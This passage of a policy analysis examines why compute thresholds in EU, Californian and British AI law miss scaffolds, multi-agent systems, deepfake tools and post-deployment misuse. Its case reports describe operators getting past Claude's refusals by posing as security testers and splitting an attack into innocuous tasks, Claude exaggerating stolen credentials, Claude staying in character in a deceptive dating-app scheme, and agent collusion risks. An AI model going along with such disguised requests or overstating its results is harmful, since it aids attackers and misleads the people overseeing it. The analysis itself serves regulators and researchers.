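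These figures are rough, for reasons Davidson and colleagues acknowledged. They ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors wanted to show off their techniques. Some of the large models in the comparisons had been undertrained for their size, which makes a small improved model look better than it should. Most gains apply to a narrow set of tasks, and several gains can't simply be multiplied together. The figures are also dated. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so any recent release's scores already include some of these gains.

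Fine-tuning for a particular ability is the only technique in the table that can use a noticeable amount of training compute. The last row covers Google's Minerva project, which trained the company's PaLM language model further on 118 GB of scientific papers. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva outscored the ordinary 540-billion-parameter PaLM on two difficult mathematics and science tests. The *s1* experiment is at the low end of compute use, with 26 minutes of fine-tuning.

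More recent measurements of scaffolds are less favorable, at least for those that use several agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In some teams the agents worked separately and pooled their results. In others they talked to each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total compute.

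The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in a game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. By the researchers' measure, teams also amplified errors, by 17.2 times when agents worked separately and by 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found no steady benefit from adding agents that all ran on the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. On college computer science, one agent scored 57% and larger groups did worse.

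The equal compute budget makes the experiment fair but probably understates what a determined user could achieve, because agents sharing a fixed budget each get less, and someone with a valuable target can pay for more. Kim and colleagues predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases, but their formula explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. Safety testers can't yet calculate how much a new scaffold will add to a model, so they have to build and test it.

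### Restricted data and equipment

Some people and institutions have resources that a model developer's testers don't. A government may have knowledge of unpublished software flaws, data on enhanced pathogens or expertise in nuclear physics, and a laboratory may have specialised instruments. Goemans and colleagues call the improvement from combining a model with such resources "asset gain". The model can be fine-tuned on an asset, or it can consult or operate the asset as it works.

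Nobody has published a measurement of asset gain, because anyone able to make one would have to reveal what they hold. Goemans and colleagues argue that the gain could be large, citing a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues which found that specialised data can improve a model as much as 1,000 times more training compute would. This support is weak because the study's estimates above 1,000 come from two projects that used no restricted data. Minerva used scientific papers, and OpenAI's InstructGPT used human examples and ratings. Davidson and colleagues also distrusted their highest estimates. One of their formulas put Minerva's gain on a mathematics test at 1,700, and at 1.2 million when the final answer was also chosen by majority vote among the model's attempts, but they considered some of that formula's results implausible.

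The lower figure for Minerva, a gain of more than 67 on hard mathematics, is a safer guide because it comes from comparing two real models. It shows that the right data can matter more than a much larger training run. How much a secret archive would add depends on its contents and on whether the model has already learned most of them from public sources.

Far fewer people can exploit this gain than can download a scaffold, and most of them work for governments. A developer can ask national security agencies to test its model with assets the developer isn't allowed to see, but the results may not apply to another country's archive.

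### Safe models in unsafe combinations

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each one is safe by itself. This is a problem for any rule that examines models one at a time. With 100 models, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and no developer is responsible for a group that includes other companies' models. A threshold on training compute makes the problem worse, because some models in a group may be too small to require testing.

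Larger groups raise further problems, which Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort by what the agents want and what their owners intended:

- **Miscoordination:** agents have the same goal but get in each other's way, like two delivery robots that each wait for the other to pass.
- **Conflict:** agents have different goals and fail to cooperate. Each may serve its owner faithfully, so making every agent obedient doesn't prevent it.
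- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they are supposed to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

They also describe conditions that make such failures more likely. For example, agents may have private information, or a small change in how they are connected may alter the behaviour of the whole group. The condition that matters most for compute rules is "emergent agency", where a group of individually harmless agents develops new abilities or goals that testing any one member would not reveal.

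Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, take this idea furthest. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and they suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of many limited agents that pass work to one another. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent finds the news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a coordinator writes the summary. They think businesses have an economic reason to build such networks, since a cheap specialist is often good enough and a frontier model costs more than most tasks are worth.

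The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because each agent in it lacks a tool that another one has, and a single agent with all the tools might write the report alone. Researchers have shown that teams of agents do better on some divisible tasks and worse on others, and that errors spread through the teams. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also showed that agents can do real damage outside a laboratory. But nobody has shown that a network of weak agents becomes generally intelligent, and Tomašev and colleagues say their proposals are for future large-scale networks. The steep losses on planning tasks count against the idea of a generally intelligent network for now, because much human work consists of steps that depend on earlier ones.

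If such a network appeared, it might be hard to recognise. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the tasks that a group of agents can do but no member can do alone, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A training threshold would not help, because every model in the network could be below it.

A very large network would still need chips. If each agent ran a 30-billion-parameter model and generated 50 tokens a second, a million agents would need about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. That would take roughly 6,000 H100 chips at 50% utilisation, and more in practice. A regulator could easily miss these chips if the agents belonged to thousands of companies.

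### How the law counts modified models

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The company's duties then cover only the modification. If it can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

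Fine-tuning very rarely comes close to this limit. The model that *s1* fine-tuned took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, over 100,000 times what the fine-tuning used. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 cost about 5% as much as V3's final training run. If another company had done that work, it would have produced one of the best reasoning models of its time without becoming a provider under the one-third test.

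The Commission set the threshold so high because developers publish huge numbers of fine-tuned models, most of them harmless, and a low threshold would put legal duties on students and small businesses. But compute is a poor way to identify the few modifications that matter. A small, well-chosen dataset can change a model more than a large, uninformative one, and removing safeguards takes almost no compute.

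California's SB 53 instead sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer combined. A company that trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and later trains it with another 6 × 10^25 therefore crosses the threshold, even if it called the model finished after the first run. Small modifications add little to the total, however. The law also seems to apply only to developers who used that much compute themselves, which would leave out a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model.

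Neither law counts computation used at inference. Ansari compared the thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging policy, and found that none of them covers it. A company can give a model 1,000 attempts at every problem, build a better scaffold or connect it to a private database without adding to the total counted under either law.

European law partly addresses these gains. Under the EU's code of practice, providers of models with systemic risk keep monitoring them after release, so they may notice when a new scaffold makes one more dangerous. This monitoring doesn't cover smaller models unless the Commission has designated them as having systemic risk.

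### Do the strongest models gain the most?

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a scaffold is only as good as the model inside it. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more and the smallest ones struggled to learn to use tools at all. Goemans and colleagues concede that Big Sleep and many other impressive systems relied on models at or near the frontier. If the best models gain the most, a regulator who examines them will also examine the most dangerous combinations.

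The evidence on teams of agents is more mixed. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, stronger underlying models scored higher under every arrangement. But adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. Teams may be less useful for better models.

Even if stronger models gain more, weaker ones can still become dangerous. Suppose an open model scores 30 on some test of dangerous ability and a frontier model scores 60, and a new scaffold adds 15 points to the first and 25 to the second. The frontier model's lead grows from 30 points to 40. But if causing the harm requires a score of 40, the open model can now cause it, because its score has risen to 45. Goemans and colleagues answer the objection similarly, arguing that more people can reach dangerous outcomes even if the most capable systems are still at the frontier.

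Rules for base models can partly account for later gains. A law can use training compute to select models for testing, then require developers to test them with the best scaffolds available and leave a margin for better ones. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a "safety buffer", with protections that start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. The developer of a closed model can repeat the tests whenever a better scaffold appears and restrict access if the margin has gone. With open weights, the margin chosen at release has to cover every scaffold that anyone builds later.

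## Why do deepfakes and voice cloning escape compute rules?

DeepNude, a program that makes fake nudes, came out in June 2019. Puri modelled his simulated deepfake campaign on it and traces it to pix2pix, a small network that converts one kind of image into another. Pix2pix's developers in Berkeley had trained one version, which turned outlines of building fronts into photographs, in under two hours on a single gaming graphics card. DeepNude's anonymous author withdrew it within days, after journalists wrote about it, but others had already copied it and clones are still in use.

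A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording of an identifiable person that looks or sounds real. Voice cloning is the audio version, in which software speaks any text in a particular person's voice. No compute threshold existed when DeepNude came out, and none written since would have covered it.

### How much compute does a fake take?

Many fake images now start from an open text-to-image model. During training, software adds noise to millions of captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was the first widely used open model of this kind. Its model card reports 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which would have cost about $600,000 to rent.

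A general model hasn't learned what a private person looks like, so someone has to train it. Ordinary fine-tuning would change all of its weights, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps those weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For a matrix of weights W, the add-on supplies two thin matrices, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 2 × 3,000 × 16 = 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many. The resulting file is small, and anyone who has the base model can use it.

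In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied thousands of such add-ons. Some were made with as few as 20 pictures of the person, though some of the most popular used around 200. According to one tutorial, making an add-on takes 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. These figures come from the model descriptions and tutorials, as the researchers made no images themselves for ethical reasons.

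Cloning a voice takes even less material. In 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which could imitate a new speaker from a three-second recording. Microsoft kept the model private, but later that year Coqui published XTTS-v2, which needed about six seconds. A programmer named James Betker had already built Tortoise, an open voice-cloning program, on eight gaming graphics cards at home.

The table gives the estimated compute in each case, assuming the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed. The figure for Tortoise is based on a full year of training, although Betker reported only several months.

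| What somebody trained | Hardware and time | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times larger 10^25 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pix, building fronts | 1 gaming card, under 2 hours | under 4 × 10^16 | over 250 million |
| Add-on for one person's likeness | 1 gaming card, 15 minutes | about 7 × 10^16 | about 140 million |
| Tortoise, voice cloning | 8 gaming cards, several months | under 9 × 10^21 | over 1,000 |
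| Stable Diffusion, first version | 150,000 hours on A100 chips | about 8 × 10^22 | about 120 |

Newer image generators are larger. Black Forest Labs, a German company, hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Flux, the open model that became popular for deepfakes after August 2024. But a generator trained with ten times as much compute as Stable Diffusion would still reach only 8% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so its provider would have to document the model and summarise the training data, but neither duty prevents people from using the model to make fake nudes.

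Someone who starts from the published Stable Diffusion model needs only the compute in the table's second row, then a few seconds on the same card to generate each picture.

### What do the counts of abuse measure?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, publishes the most careful counts. They are easy to misread. Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which may contain one image or hundreds. Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts single images and videos, and gives a rise of only 14%. Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives the number of still images, Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material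 online*, gives the number of videos, and The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) supplies the previous year's videos. Together they show what changed:

| Realistic AI-generated material the IWF confirmed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 (implied by the 14% rise) | 8,029 |
| Still images | about 7,000 (implied) | 4,586 |
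| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |

If the implied figures are right, the number of still images fell by about a third while videos went from almost none to thousands. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

AI images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity dealt with in 2025. They still cause harm, because offenders often train their models on pictures of real victims and then produce new images of the same children. The counts also cover only images that analysts found and confirmed, and nobody knows how many more are on private computers.

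According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, British children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them made 420 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may not involve AI, and a reporting service will get more reports as it becomes better known, even if the abuse stays level.

Surveys reach people who never report anything, but their questions are often imprecise. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Hundreds of pupils can hear about the same picture, so this doesn't mean 15% were victims. They cite another in which 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" a sexual deepfake, which doesn't necessarily mean the picture was of them.

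For adults, the best evidence of scale is the supply of tools. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 downloadable models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, at the end of 2024. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times in two years. Of the 2,083 likeness models the researchers labelled by hand on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% imitated women. Not all of these women were widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

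Download counts don't show how many images users made or how many people were harmed, and the tags don't show what the images depicted. About 15% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. The supply was also fairly concentrated. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded these models, and one of them had uploaded 975.

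### How much fraud uses cloned voices, and can people hear it?

Official fraud figures rarely separate fraud that uses AI from fraud that doesn't. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2023 and, according to Puri, named generative AI as a key driver. But victims had already reported about $2.7 billion in 2022, before most of today's tools existed, so AI can't account for most of the 2023 total.

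Estimates from security companies are weaker still. McAfee reported that 25% of American adults it surveyed had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. But McAfee sells protection against scams, several respondents may know the same victim, and people who take a frightening call usually can't tell whether the voice came from a machine or an actor. SlashNext's widely quoted 1,265% increase covers phishing of every kind in the year after ChatGPT came out.

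Individual cases are better documented. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the firm's finance chief and several colleagues. Criminals also impersonate public figures. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* describes the European Commission's preliminary findings of 3 December 2026 that Facebook and Instagram had shown millions of deceptive adverts, some with AI-made celebrities or politicians recommending an investment. The Commission's count also includes scam adverts made without AI, and Meta can still contest the findings.

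People are poor at spotting fakes. Puri cites two experiments in which participants recognised about 60% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Bray and colleagues (2023) used faces from a model with fewer than a billion parameters. Advice on what to look for made no significant difference, and participants were confident whether or not they were right. Warren and colleagues (2024) used recordings from small open speech models, including one with under 10 million parameters.

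*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes a test that resembles voice-cloning fraud more closely. Listeners heard two short recordings and judged whether the speaker was the same. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of that voice, they said yes about 80% of the time.

None of these tests matches a real phone call. The participants knew that some of the voices or faces were fake, and a worried parent has no such warning, which suggests that people are worse at detecting fakes in real calls. But a parent knows the child's voice far better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, and can ask a question that only the child could answer. A cheap model also doesn't have to fool everyone, because a gang that makes 1,000 calls may need only a few to succeed.

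### Grok did the damage through a website

A large closed model caused the biggest known burst of image abuse. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs, even strangers, in response to a short text request. The resulting images appeared on X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more.

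That number comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which also estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, as the Hungarian news site 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports. That is about 190 a minute. The group extrapolated both figures from a sample, and it counted swimwear as "sexualised", so many of the pictures would have been legal. The 23,000 images of children are nearly three times the number the IWF confirmed in all of 2025, but the IWF counts only material it judges criminal.

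Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) describes a second study that supports the same conclusion, in which the research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok. In 53% of the images, people wore very little. Of those, 81% showed women and 2% seemed to show someone aged 18 or under, according to the Google model used to classify them.

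xAI had no shortage of compute. Epoch AI estimates that it trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU threshold, although the company hasn't published the figure for its image generator. The EU's strictest duties therefore applied to a Grok model before the scandal, but the code of practice requires providers to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Intimate images aren't among them.

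The scandal ended when X restricted what its service let users do, without retraining a frontier model. X first limited Grok's image tool to paying customers. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it an insult that Grok would still make sexualised images for money, in a statement carried by nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and by 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

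The change was incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented. The official cases have also been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October with no provisional finding, and the regulator had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut it off.

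European law also had a suitable tool in the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle notes that X's risk reports never assessed Grok, and she wonders whether Europe needs more AI law or should first enforce what it has. The Grok case supports enforcing existing law first for large platforms. It is weak evidence about people who run Stable Diffusion on their own gaming cards, because neither X nor the Commission can cut off their access to the model.

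### Removal duties and bans on tools

The US **Take It Down Act**, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required websites that carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules.

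The deadline matters to victims because a picture can spread through a school in an afternoon. But the law applies only once someone publishes an image or threatens to, and it puts no duty on whoever built the tool. A victim also has to know the picture exists and ask each site separately to remove it.

Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation expect the takedown duty to lead sites to remove lawful material. Sites risk a penalty for leaving up an illegal image but not for removing a legal one, and 48 hours gives them little time to check. The act gives the person who posted the image no right to appeal and sets no specific penalty for a false request. Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) found that nearly 30% of the copyright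 removal requests it examined were questionable, even though copyright law allows appeals. The risk of wrongful removal is a good reason to add an appeal but a weaker reason to give up the deadline, since few people have a legitimate need to show a fake nude of a stranger.

The **EU ban** applies earlier, to the AI systems themselves. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, since 2 December 2026 no one may put an AI system on the European market that generates child abuse material, or intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, unless it has adequate safeguards. A company can break the rule without intending to make a nudification app. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, warns that the ban covers general-purpose generators without reasonable protections, and recommends filtering the training data, the requests and the results. A service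 like Grok would therefore have to block such images or leave the EU market, however much compute was used to train it.

The fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Both providers and users can break the rule, but the AI Act's definition of a user ("deployer") excludes people acting for personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who makes a fake of a classmate at home therefore falls under national criminal law instead.

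The EU's ban on AI nudification is too new to judge. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported a day after the ban took effect that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, mapped 181 such sites, which had more than 40 million unique visitors a month on average, according to 444.hu. Many services operate from outside Europe. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to force at least the large companies to think about protection.

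Critics also object to the details of the EU's ban on nudify apps. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* reports a concern that national authorities may lack the legal powers to enforce it. The article quotes Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, who thinks that protecting only "identifiable" people makes it too hard for victims to qualify. If the face is cropped out of an image, for example, only the victim's friends may recognise the body.

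**British law** covers several stages of deepfake production. A 2025 act made it a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else for one. The government has since moved to ban nudification tools. In *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*, Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, doubted that a ban aimed at single-purpose apps would cover a chatbot like Grok. The EU's wording was meant to cover such chatbots. The UK government also plans to let approved bodies test whether models can generate abuse images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation welcomes this but points out that companies still have no legal duty to run such tests before releasing a model.

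### App stores, hosts and payment firms

Nudification businesses get most of their customers through a few large companies. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps away from users. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against intimate images and deepfakes.

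Some evidence suggests that hosts can limit the spread of harmful models. Civitai prohibited photorealistic models of children and enforced the rule. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for child abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no photorealistic models of minors in their study. Models of adult women multiplied on the site over the same period because Civitai's policy covered the pictures advertising them but didn't clearly forbid the models themselves.

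Payment companies helped to close that gap. In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment firms. The same month MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, shut down after a service provider dropped it. Neither the ban nor the shutdown removed files people had already saved. The news site 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 of Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Moving a model takes minutes, but fewer people find a copy on an obscure page than one in a searchable catalogue with a "Celebrity" tag.

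Pressure on payments harms lawful speech. A card company doesn't hold hearings, and it may find it cheaper to drop a whole site than to review its content. Artists and sex workers who publish legal adult material can lose their income this way, with no court to appeal to.

### Watermarks and detectors

The EU also requires AI generators to mark their output as artificial with machine-readable labels, usually a hidden pattern in the image or sound or a signed record attached to the file. Generators already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start. The labels can help a newspaper or platform sort ordinary AI pictures, but they do much less against abuse. The original Stable Diffusion code added an invisible watermark, which a user could switch off by deleting one line. A label also doesn't undo the humiliation of a fake nude, because the people sharing it often know it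 is fake.

Detectors are meant to recognise fakes that carry no mark. They work well on the kinds of fake they were trained on but less well on new ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested open-source detectors on material that circulated on social media in 2024. A standard measure of their accuracy was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in older tests. Commercial detectors did better than open-source ones but worse than human forensic experts.

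Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 use cloned voices, and its software catches 90% of the clones while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine callers. It will flag 90 cloned voices and 4,995 genuine callers, so more than 98% of its alarms will be false. The bank can avoid most of these false alarms by not relying on the voice. If a caller asks for a large transfer, an employee can hang up and ring the number the bank already has on file.

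## What goes wrong after a frontier model has been lawfully trained?

Deepfake tools mostly escape compute rules because they need so little computation. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude need a great deal, and legislators wrote the thresholds with their developers in mind. But the thresholds apply to training, so a company can report its training run, test the model, publish a safety framework and start selling access before any customer uses it. Some European duties continue after that, such as reporting serious incidents, but those reports reach the regulator only after the harm has happened.

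### What would a meter on the chips show?

Suppose a bank's security engineer and a thief both ask a chatbot to look for weak points in the bank's server. If the requests and answers are equally long, the chips do the same amount of work, because the model puts every token through the same calculation. Providers also process many customers' requests together, so even a precise record of one chip's activity would mix the thief's request with other people's.

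Large-scale abuse hardly stands out either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real ones and got through about 2.36 million messages. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models. If Claude used 100 billion weights for each token, and each message took 2,000 tokens of reading and writing, the compute for the whole fortnight was

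2 × (100 × 10^9) × (2.36 × 10^6 × 2,000) ≈ 9 × 10^20 FLOP

Two H100 chips at 50% utilisation could do that in 11 days. Real services are less efficient, but even 20 chips would be hard to notice among the many thousands a large provider runs.

The text of a request can reveal as little about misuse as the computation does. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. In a few exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude did note the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but it stayed in character. In another case, a buyer for Russian defence customers asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, all normal office tasks. An investigator can recognise such schemes only by comparing many conversations and checking them against payment details and network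 addresses, and usually only the provider has all these records.

### Espionage and a criminal break-in

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data, stopping at a few points for a person to approve the next step. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

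Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got round this by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The activity went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

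Much of this account rests on Anthropic's word. The report names no victims and contains no technical traces for other investigators to check. Anthropic inferred the figure of 80% to 90% from the speed and number of requests, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. According to the report, Claude also often exaggerated, which is a reason to doubt that hacking can be fully automatic. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

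By September 2026, Anthropic had found AI systems carrying out attacks for every type of attacker it investigated, including a Russian espionage group, criminals and an activist with stolen access keys.

In Google's best-known case, nobody knows which model the attackers used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations at once through a zero-day, a flaw the software's developers don't yet know about. The flaw was in a popular program for administering computers, and it let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google alerted the developers and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack, but it doesn't explain how it found the criminals' script.

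Google is highly confident that AI helped find the flaw and exploit it. The script was full of tutorial-style comments and contained an invented severity score, which is good evidence that a model wrote it. This is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that language models are good at spotting this kind of mistake in a program's logic, while conventional scanners tend to miss it. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own Gemini model, so it had no account to ban.

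### Scams from Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network that very likely operated from Cambodia, probably in or near the city of Poipet. OpenAI started investigating after a tip from WhatsApp and announced on 31 July that it had banned the network's accounts. The scammers had used ChatGPT to invent romantic partners and investment experts, translate messages to their targets, and produce images of forged passports and legal notices. Some posed as police officers and demanded fines for crimes the victims hadn't committed.

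The scammers' messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of people, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. Other messages dealt with workers' debts, disciplinary fines and apparent escape attempts. Some of the people writing to victims may have been trafficked themselves, although OpenAI couldn't establish anyone's circumstances.

Similar networks keep appearing despite OpenAI's bans. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts, probably Cambodian, that offered people in Britain high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered another apparently Cambodian crime group that October, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Nobody has shown that the same people ran these networks.

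### Scientists with something to hide

Anthropic's September 2026 report also includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons work. The company believes no other firm had published such evidence. The users were working scientists who got around Anthropic's ban on access from their regions. Some had state support, and one project was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and nothing in the report shows that anyone made a weapon.

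The first case came to light in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research concerned changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to an unofficial platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their location. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later registered subscriptions under new identities. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform came to send it to more permissive models from other companies. Claude later helped edit the project's research documents.

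Claude's contribution varied widely. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but filters blocked this work on stronger models, leaving only two older, weaker ones available. Anthropic judged their help mostly clerical. In the third case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. They also allowed most of the work on venoms and toxins in the last two cases, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts studying new compounds.

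Outsiders can't check these judgements, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists. More information might not settle the matter, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the people running it may not know which. Thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret Biopreparat programme worked on biological weapons, and most of them thought their research was basic or defensive. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

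### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

Those scientists already had training and equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI can give laboratory skills to people who have neither. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy. About half the participants had only the internet, and the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Neither group received protocols or training on the equipment.

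Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), but the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

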